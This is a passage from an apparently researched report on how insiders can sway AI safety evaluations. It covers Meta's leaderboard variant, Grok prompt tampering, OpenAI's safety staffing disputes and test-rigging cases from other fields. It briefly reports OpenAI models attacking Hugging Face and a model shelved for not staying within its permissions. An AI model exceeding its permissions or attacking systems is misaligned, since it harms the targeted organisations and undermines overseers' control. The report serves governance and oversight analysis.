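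Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it did not completely hide the difference. LMArena nevertheless changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in other benchmarks, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, flatly denied. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By then he had fallen out with the company's new AI leadership. His statement supports the complaint about switching models but does not establish that anyone trained on test questions.

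Meta could also gain from trying many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed several of the paper's conclusions. If all 27 variants had been equally good, and chance had moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would have landed about 20 points above its true level on average. Luck of this size would explain only part of the gap between second place and 32nd, and most of the gap probably came from the tuning.

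The case shows that staff at a large AI company were willing to present a specially prepared model in a way that misled people about the product. A company wants its model to look capable on a leaderboard, but a high score for hacking or biology in a safety test can delay a launch, so the case doesn't show that staff would do the same in a safety test. Testing one checkpoint and releasing another would be the same method, though. People noticed the switch at Meta because they could download the public model and compare it, which is rarely possible with the internal checkpoints used in safety tests.

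Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval. The company reversed it.

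In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

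These explanations came from xAI, which had an interest in attributing the changes to individuals and did not publicly identify the person responsible for the May change. If its account is accurate, one employee could alter a product with millions of users despite a rule requiring review. An employee with similar access to test software could presumably change a time limit or a grading instruction. xAI's users noticed the strange answers within hours, but a lower score on an internal test would look much less strange, and far fewer people would see it.

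### What became of the Preparedness team

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is about who is left to do safety testing. OpenAI set up the team in October 2023. Its founding head, Aleksander Mądry, led it for less than a year before the company moved him to another research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

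The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved the team at the end of July 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the Financial Times linked the change to a drive to cut secondary projects, as part of which Altman had asked employees to concentrate on ChatGPT and the company's main goals. Senior staff elsewhere in the company took over the team's subjects. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic to run the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

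Despite OpenAI's denial, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August. She also noted that nobody appeared to have lost their job over the change, but that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

The reorganisation could make insider influence easier or harder, though it is not a case of such influence and nobody has pointed to a test result that it changed. Cyber specialists who work together have more colleagues who can check their results, which would reduce key-person dependence. But a separate testing team can compare how strictly it treats different dangers, and might notice if the testers of biological risks tried much harder than the testers of cyber risks. That comparison now seems to fall largely to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

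Turnover among people with relevant experience has also been considerable. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) lists three recent departures reported by the Financial Times: safety leader Johannes Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and ethics chief Chloe Bakalar. People leave companies for many reasons, but each departure means fewer people at OpenAI remember how it tested its earlier models.

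### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The dispute grew out of an argument about whether people will still be able to read how AI models reason. Many models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which researchers can search for signs of bad behaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to do this. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

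During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

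Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak told colleagues that he feared METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. The two men communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

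On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

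Korbak and Balesni say they were given different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access had not been the problem, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

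On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, including the Safety Advisory Group. They argued that Korbak had believed he was following company policy during an investigation whose rules OpenAI was still making up, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They asked the company to admit outside safety auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, protect open discussion with outside researchers, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

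OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with these recommendations and stood by the dismissals. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Later in October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details.

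OpenAI's account is broadly plausible. The design of a new model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish evidence against named people. The three had openly criticised the industry for some time before OpenAI acted, which fits the company's claim that it tolerates criticism. Korbak had posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI does.

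Some evidence also supports the researchers' account. OpenAI has not told the public which information it accuses them of mishandling, and they say it has not told them in writing either. The company dismissed two people who had worked on an investigation that badly embarrassed it, one of whom had argued for giving the investigators more access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's view that the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

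Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule that many employees ignored, but against people whom some managers already found troublesome. Testing this would require the policy in force in August and information about how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal. The deleted messages would have been better evidence than either, because they might have shown a leak or cleared the researchers. By setting them to disappear, the researchers lost their best defence, though Korbak regards disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

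Others have interpreted the case in light of OpenAI's past. In April 2024 the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the new dismissals believed the researchers, but that the public facts fit anything from a pretext to an offence that left OpenAI no choice. Aschenbrenner's disputed dismissal is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence about these three people, but it does not show whether their dismissals were justified.

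The dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to report, though nobody claims that they changed the result of a particular evaluation. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, and Wang worries that staff will not tell auditors what is really happening. Both are in a dispute with the company. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because its staff do not know what the three did wrong and so cannot be sure how to avoid it. Evaluators have particular reason to pay attention, because Korbak says he learned of his dismissal from the head of safety, and the leaders of OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities report to the holder of that post.

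The matter remained unresolved in late November. In their October letter, the 20 House Democrats gave Altman until 13 November to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to say what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded outside assessors. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

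### A release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has also acted on unfavorable test results. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had announced that it would not release the model.

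This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's internal evaluations can work as intended. Staff obtained an unwelcome result, it reached people who could act on it, and they gave up a planned launch. The company made other sacrifices that year. In August it had paused work on the original Astra because the model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, even though this uses about 20% more computing power.

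The circumstances make it hard to generalise from the decision. By late September OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and tried to breach other organisations, and lawmakers and journalists were watching the company closely. A release that went wrong would have been extremely damaging, so OpenAI may have had an unusually strong commercial reason to be cautious. It faced no such scrutiny when it tested GPT-4o in 2024. Outsiders are also more likely to learn of a bad result when it stops a launch than when someone explains it away and the launch goes ahead, so one shelved model doesn't show how often companies launch despite bad results.

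Zvi noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 19 November, less than eight weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor. OpenAI published a system card, its own report on the new model and its safety tests. Eight weeks may have been enough to correct the fault. But the delay also gave OpenAI a strong reason to hope that the next round of tests would go better, and its own staff again had to judge whether it had.

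## What do test-rigging cases in other fields show?

Nobody has publicly proved that staff at an AI company falsified a safety test, so the most detailed evidence of how people rig tests comes from other fields. Courts or official investigators have examined all five cases below, which range from fraud by one chemist to engineers who kept quiet about a bad result. In each case, an institution relied on a few people to measure something that others could not easily check.

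### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

Annie Dookhan spent nine years testing suspected drugs for criminal cases at the Hinton laboratory in Boston. In August 2012 she admitted skipping required tests and tampering with samples to turn negative results positive. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) concluded that she acted alone. She was trying to improve her productivity and reputation, according to JURIST's *Massachusetts Supreme Court dismisses 21,000 drug convictions following chemist misconduct* (2017).

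Dookhan's output alone was suspicious. In March 2011 the laboratory's records credited her with 715 samples. Of these, 37 were marked "not tested", and the other 678 come to almost 30 per weekday. A more senior chemist, Michael Lawler, thought this was impossible and began secretly checking her discarded microscope slides to see whether she was doing the slower tests. He took his suspicions to his union, where an official warned him against defaming a colleague. Two other chemists reported that Dookhan had forged their initials on paperwork. Her supervisor, Charles Salemi, decided that she was rushing.

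Managers had checked her work once, in January 2010. Salemi suggested putting Lawler in her room as team leader, but the director above him, Julianne Nassif, ordered an audit of one month's paperwork instead. The auditors checked the forms but not the underlying data. They missed that, for one of the samples they covered, the confirming machine had failed to find cocaine in two runs before a third gave a strong positive.

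In June 2011, evidence staff discovered that Dookhan had 90 samples nobody had assigned to her. Five days later, they found that someone had filled the gaps in the logbook with a colleague's forged initials. Nassif moved Dookhan to a desk job writing the laboratory's protocols, which some chemists took for a promotion. But Dookhan kept testing samples for weeks and reviewed quality-control records until September. Nassif and her superior told nobody higher up for more than five months.

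The authorities learned how serious the problem was when the state police took over the laboratory in July 2012. Within days, two employees asked to speak privately with the new director. The New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) argues that the laboratory's problems had stayed invisible because it had no feedback loop independent of management. In 2017 the courts dismissed 21,587 cases, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017).

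Some defence lawyers reject the finding that Dookhan was the only culprit. Wood & Nathanson's *Emails reveal new evidence of misconduct at Hinton Drug Laboratory* points to Sonja Farak, a chemist known for misconduct at the state laboratory in Amherst, who had also worked at Hinton. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General has since published an account of its methods, in which it states that the investigation covered Farak and the other chemists.

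### Ronald Harris and the slot machines

Ronald Harris worked in the electronics division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, where he helped make sure that slot machines were fair. He secretly wrote a program for the laptops that the board's agents used to inspect machines in casinos. When an honest colleague connected a laptop to check a machine, the program altered the machine so that a certain sequence of bets would produce a jackpot, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*.

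He did it for money. Three companions collected jackpots, though two of them said they had been duped. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 through the group's tax forms but conceded that nobody knew the total. An investigator for the state's attorney general concluded that nobody else at the board had taken part, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AG secretly probed gaming board*.

Nevada's own controls did not catch Harris. By late 1994 he had also worked out how to predict the results of some electronic games without tampering with them. In January 1995 an accomplice, Reid McNeal, hit a $100,000 keno jackpot at a casino in Atlantic City, New Jersey, and was arrested before the casino paid. *Reid E. McNeal*, an entry in the State of New Jersey's list of people barred from casinos, records that the two men allegedly used proprietary software information. Nevada uncovered the slot machine scheme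 only after the arrest. A judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison.

The board's chairman, William Bible, called it "possibly the most serious cheating effort in the history of gambling". It involved only $42,000, but casinos and players had relied on the board's inspections to know which machines they could trust.

### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

Dookhan and Harris deceived their employers, whereas the staff of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory were following orders. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated the laboratory for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and concluded in 2016 that from at least late 2011 until August 2015, the laboratory hid positive tests when Russia's Ministry of Sport told it to. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts were present, Russian staff and security officers secretly swapped incriminating urine for clean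 urine at night.

McLaren linked the scheme to Russia's poor results at the previous Winter Olympics and found that the laboratory's staff had no real choice about taking part. More than 1,000 athletes were involved or benefited. Russian officials have denied that the state ran a doping programme.

WADA had accredited the laboratory, and the caps on the sample bottles were supposed to be impossible to reopen without obvious damage, but neither precaution stopped the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, and a security service working together. Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, had begun sending WADA written warnings in 2010, but WADA said it had no power at the time to investigate inside a country. He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, eventually went to the German broadcaster ARD, which showed their evidence in December 2014. Rodchenkov later fled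 to the United States and described the Sochi swaps to The New York Times.

The stored samples made it possible to test his story. McLaren's experts found scratches inside some of the caps, and some of the urine contained more salt than a healthy person could produce. But it can be much easier to show that a scheme existed than to show which results it changed. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the sanctions against 28 of 39 Russian athletes because there was not enough evidence against each of them individually.

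### The banks' LIBOR submissions

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark used to set interest payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. For the US dollar rate, the administrators for years took 16 answers, discarded the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight. This protected the benchmark against a single extreme answer, but a bank could still shift the average slightly.

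If one of the middle eight banks raised its answer by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight, the average would rise by 0.005 points. That would change three months' interest on a $10 billion contract by $125,000 ($10 billion × 0.00005 × ¼). Traders with large positions therefore asked the staff who submitted the rates to raise or lower them slightly.

Britain's Financial Services Authority described the rigging when it fined Barclays and UBS in 2012. At UBS, it found more than 2,000 written requests to influence rate submissions between 2005 and 2010, and at least 45 people who took part or knew. Some of the people who submitted rates also traded on them. The bank's internal auditors examined the business area five times without noticing the manipulation. Barclays had another motive during the financial crisis, when a high rate would have suggested that other banks were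 afraid to lend to it, so its managers told staff to submit lower rates.

Outsiders had hints of the problem four years before the first large fines. In April 2008 a Barclays employee admitted to an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not submitting honest rates, and The Wall Street Journal questioned the benchmark that spring. Banks eventually paid about $9 billion in penalties. The damage to borrowers and savers is much harder to calculate, because a rate that was too low helped one side of a contract as much as it hurt the other.

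Courts have struggled to decide what counted as a false answer. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had failed to show that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two other traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, because their trial judges had told the juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, which was for the juries to decide. The Supreme Court added that a properly instructed jury would have had ample evidence to convict Hayes.

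### Boeing's certifying engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers act on its behalf in checking that a design meets safety rules. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a certification unit of about 1,500 people.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, and none of them told the agency, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure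 (2020).

Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus aircraft and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the certifying employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

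The problem became public through two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. It is unclear whether any of the certifying engineers intended to deceive anyone. They may have considered the ten-second response an outlier, or thought that someone else would deal with it.

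### What recurs

| Case | People involved | Motive or pressure | Duration | Control that failed | How it came to light | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dookhan | One, by the official account | Reputation for productivity | Up to nine years | Supervision and a paperwork audit | Staff spoke to new management | 21,587 cases dismissed |
| Harris | One insider, three companions | Money | Start unclear, ended January 1995 | Nobody checked the inspection software | Jackpot in another state | At least $42,000, true total unknown |
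| Moscow | Laboratory staff, ministry and security service | State orders, Olympic medals | About four years | Accreditation, observers and sealed bottles | Whistleblowers and journalists | Over 1,000 athletes involved or helped |
| LIBOR | At least 45 took part or knew at UBS alone | Trading profit, the bank's image | About five years at UBS | Compliance staff and five internal audits | Journalists and regulators | About $9 billion in penalties, losses uncertain |
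| Boeing | At least four certifying staff knew of one bad test | Schedule and training costs | 2012 to 2019 | Oversight of delegated engineers | Two crashes | 346 deaths |

In most of these cases, the people who produced the result also had some control over the evidence that could have exposed them. Harris wrote the software that inspectors relied on. Dookhan reviewed quality-control records, and a colleague later found that she had falsified some of them. Rodchenkov ran the laboratory that would normally have detected doping. They were experts, or at least seemed to be, which gave managers a reason to leave them alone. The AI engineer described earlier, who is responsible for a company's test software, is in much the same position as Harris.

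People usually knew or suspected that something was wrong. Harris is the exception, since there is no sign that a colleague warned anyone about him. In the other cases, the warnings reached people who would have had to do something unpleasant, such as halt a productive laboratory or offend a powerful member state. The inspector general's investigators thought Nassif may have kept quiet about the missing samples partly to protect a federal grant. Treating each warning as minor was easier, and no warning proved much on its own.

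The checks tended to examine something close to the result instead of the result itself. Hinton's auditors read forms, and the laboratory's quality controls mainly checked whether its instruments worked. UBS's auditors reviewed the business area but missed the requests. A reviewer at an AI company who confirms that every box in a Capabilities Report is filled in would make the same mistake, and would learn more by rerunning ten tasks.

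A change of management, another state's authorities, journalists, foreign regulators or an accident exposed the five cases; ordinary internal checks exposed none of them. This supports giving staff a way to report concerns without going through their own managers, but it does not prove that outside evaluators would have done better. WADA was an outside body with experts on site in Sochi, and the FAA was a regulator with legal powers, yet neither exposed the rigging in the case it oversaw.

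The direction of the error depended on what superiors rewarded. Dookhan produced false positives, which this report calls false alarms, and the Moscow laboratory produced false all-clears. An AI company that rewards its testers for finding spectacular dangers could also get false alarms.

### How well the insider-threat guide fits

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear facilities from past failures at intelligence agencies, banks, casinos and elsewhere. Most of its examples concern theft, sabotage or murder, so the five cases above are a fair test of whether the lessons also apply to rigged measurements.

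Their lesson about red flags is the most relevant. They describe Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, his superiors knew he would soon transfer, and his written evaluations were all positive. Dookhan's managers behaved much like Hasan's, though much less was at stake. They also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had previously worried supervisors or colleagues. But that figure covers only known culprits, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues.

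Bunn and Sagan also warn managers about the "halo effect", the assumption that someone they like must be trustworthy. Nassif considered Dookhan an outstanding employee even after the June 2011 forgery. Bunn and Sagan's warning against relying on background checks applies less well to her case, because Hinton did too little checking. Dookhan had lied about her degree, which a call to the university would probably have revealed. That might have kept her out of the laboratory, but a background check would not have stopped a trader at UBS or an engineer at Boeing.

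The Sochi bottles also show the risk of depending on a single protection. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tested, in about five minutes on average and in ways the usual inspections missed. McLaren's team did eventually find the scratches on the bottles, so a seal or log can still be useful if someone inspects it properly and compares it with other evidence.

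Harris illustrates their point that insiders know how to get around security measures. Their own example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia and searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, apply similar thinking to AI companies, warning that a rogue employee could sabotage safety research, for example by corrupting evaluations. They want companies to tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access and what security violations have occurred. They suggest putting this information in a confidential annex because a public description of the defences could help a malicious insider.

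Bunn and Sagan's guide also stresses disgruntled employees, which fits the five cases here less well. In the sabotage study, 92% of the cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a demotion or dispute, but disgruntlement explains little in these five. Dookhan was eager to please and worked extra hours without asking for pay. The traders wanted profits, and Boeing's engineers worked for a company in a hurry. An AI company that watched only its unhappy staff could miss the people most likely to produce a convenient result, and might instead watch those who complain about rushed tests.

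Conspiracies also look more important in test-rigging. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. Many insiders acted together in at least two of the five cases above, Moscow and LIBOR. Five famous cases can't be used to estimate a rate, but cooperation is likely to be more common in test-rigging than in theft. A thief has to hide from the employer, while people who rig a test in the employer's favour can ask one another for help by email, as the LIBOR traders did.

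This is also the main limit of treating insider influence as a security problem. Bunn and Sagan assume that the organisation wants to stop the insider. Their advice to build a culture where everyone takes security seriously is good, but it depends on leaders who want that culture. In Moscow, the leadership wanted the false result. Boeing's leadership wanted fast, cheap certification, which made an unwelcome result harder to report. The vetting statistics that Delaney and colleagues recommend could expose a lax company, but they would not reveal a chief executive who allows one week for testing.

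### How far the comparison carries to AI

The biggest difference is that a drug sample either contains cocaine or does not, so another laboratory can test what remains of it against a known standard. After the Dookhan scandal, investigators had hundreds of samples from the Hinton laboratory retested, and the results confirmed the laboratory's findings in the "vast majority" of cases, according to news coverage that Smith Forensic (2016) quotes. The samples came from a wider review of the laboratory, so the retests do not show how often Dookhan herself was wrong, but they gave the courts some independent evidence about the laboratory.

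An AI evaluation often has no agreed right answer of this kind. Testers can rerun a hacking task to see whether the model breaks in, but they can't look up whether it would "significantly increase" the danger of a biological attack. The answer depends on which attackers they have in mind, how hard those attackers would try and what they could do without the model. A second team that gets a different answer may have found a mistake or made a different assumption.

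LIBOR is therefore a closer parallel than the drug laboratory. The banks were also estimating something hypothetical, the rate at which they could borrow, and could defend a range of answers. A trader could ask for the most convenient answer within that range. Capability thresholds leave similar room for judgement, and an AI company could repeatedly benefit from it without reporting a figure that an outsider could prove false. Investigators caught the traders mainly because the traders had put their requests in writing. When everyone on an AI team knows that a launch is days away, there is less need to request a convenient result, so investigators may find less written evidence.

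The Boeing case shows how an assumption can decide a safety judgement. Pilots who responded in four seconds could probably handle the fault, but a ten-second response was likely to end in disaster. The number of attempts or the attacker's assumed skill can matter as much in an AI evaluation. Boeing had a simulator result that contradicted its assumption, but an AI company that never runs the stronger test may have no such result to withhold.

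AI evaluations are in some respects easier to repeat than drug tests. Police destroy drug samples when a case ends, and a urine sample runs out, but a company can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again years later. Models respond somewhat differently from one attempt to the next, so the tester needs enough runs to average out chance. The tester also needs the original settings and access to the model, which outsiders usually lack. If those conditions are met, a suspicious score on a hacking evaluation may be easier to check than a suspicious drug certificate.

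A company would find it harder to notice a suspicious score. Dookhan's output stood out because other chemists did the same job every day. A frontier AI company may evaluate only a few major models a year, each different from the last, so there is no normal rate to compare one tester against. Defendants and their lawyers also had a strong reason to challenge Dookhan's results. If testers wrongly clear a model of biological danger, nobody in particular is harmed until someone misuses it. That may never happen, so even a badly wrong result could go uncorrected.

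Investigators also took years to establish what had happened in most of these cases. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so by the time anyone proved that its safety test had been too weak, the company would have released several successors, perhaps after testing them in the same way.

### Cases that nobody caught

All of these cases were exposed, and they probably differ from those that weren't. If a scheme has a 10% chance of exposure in each year it runs, a one-year scheme has a 10% chance of coming to light and a nine-year scheme has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The nine-year scheme is therefore about six times as likely to appear in a list like this one. Large, crude schemes with many written messages are probably overrepresented too.

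The famous cases may make insider influence look more like deliberate fraud than it usually is. An AI tester who drops six inconvenient tasks before just one launch would differ greatly from them, as would a team that sincerely believes it has tried hard enough. The famous cases also make internal controls look worse than they are, because a scheme that a supervisor stops in its first week rarely leads to a public inquiry.

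Nuclear security has a similar gap. Bunn and Sagan note that in some known thefts of nuclear material, nobody had noticed anything missing. They reasonably infer that insiders were responsible, but because the losses went unnoticed, the facilities' own records could not have shown how common such thefts were. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by choosing subjects before anyone knows who will cheat, as they have done in studies of staff rotation and of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

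## How can evaluators be made independent inside the company?

Evaluators are independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in a result can reward or punish them for it. Companies often claim independence in general terms that are hard to test. It helps to ask narrower questions: who appoints, pays, promotes and can dismiss the evaluators; whether any of their pay depends on a launch; who they report to; and whether they can take a finding to the board without permission. A board member or outside reviewer could find most of the answers in employment contracts, an organisation chart and a committee's charter.

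A company can get most of these safeguards right and still not make its evaluators independent. For example, a head of evaluations might report to the board's safety committee and be able to phone its chair at any time, but if the chief executive sets her bonus, she knows that delivering bad news may reduce it. Boeing's certifying engineers were in a similar position, since they acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them.

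The terms of a bonus matter as much as who sets it. If a tester gets $40,000 when a model ships by the end of the quarter, spending two more weeks on elicitation could cost her the bonus. Paying her the same amount for each danger she finds would encourage false alarms. A fixed salary is safer, perhaps with a bonus that depends on whether someone else can reproduce her results.

Internal auditors, who check a company's own controls and report to its board, have dealt with these questions for decades. Their benchmark in the UK and Ireland is the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice*. NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control* explains that the chief internal auditor reports mainly to the chair of the board's audit committee and only secondarily to the chief executive. The auditor may also attend executive committee meetings, which is useful because managers discuss deadlines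 there.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges the results of the company's tests but does not run them. The company's 2025 framework answers some questions about the group's independence.

| Part of independence | What the 2025 framework provides |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and the chair |
| Pay and promotion | No rule, though the members are leaders within the company |
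| Pay tied to a launch | No rule |
| Reporting line | Recommendations go to the chief executive or the delegate |
| Dismissal | No rule on removal, but terms last one year and the same executive decides on reappointment |
| Access to the board | The board's committee can demand information from the executive, but the group has no stated right to approach the committee |

An executive who disliked a member's advice could wait for the member's term to end and choose someone else, without having to dismiss anyone. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's independence may depend on that of one person. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the chair in April 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson told the publication that OpenAI had just brought all its safety governance under the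 group. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is reasonable for an adviser but odd for a body that may need to disrupt a launch.

In the group's defence, executives normally choose their own advisers, and an executive who wants honest advice may choose better advisers than a board that meets a few times a year. Senior members are probably harder to intimidate than a test engineer. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, which a later inquiry could review.

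But the group is a poor substitute for an independent check. Two changes would help without slowing any launch. The board's committee could approve appointments and removals, and the chair could meet the committee regularly without executives present.

### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The first line is the operating staff, who make and sell the product and have to manage the risks it creates. The second is the risk staff, who help them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in the work and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

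At an AI company, the team that trains a model would belong to the operating staff, and a separate evaluation team would belong to the risk staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would also belong to the risk staff, because it helps decide what happens to a model. The group also oversees whether OpenAI follows its own framework, so if the board relied on it for that oversight, the group would be checking its own work.

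The hacking test described earlier shows what internal audit could add. An auditor who picked the test from a list and asked for every run and every exclusion would find that the reported 59% had been 64% before the team dropped six solved tasks. She would tell the board's committee that the 59% is unreliable, without having to decide whether the model is dangerous, and the committee could ask for a new analysis before the launch.

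The model has critics, and having three layers of control does not guarantee that any of them works. UBS's internal auditors, for example, missed the LIBOR manipulation. People in each layer may also be less careful because they assume that someone in another layer will catch mistakes.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest argument for bringing internal audit to AI. It argues that boards are weak because outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large a risk is, but the board also needs someone to tell it how much to trust that report.

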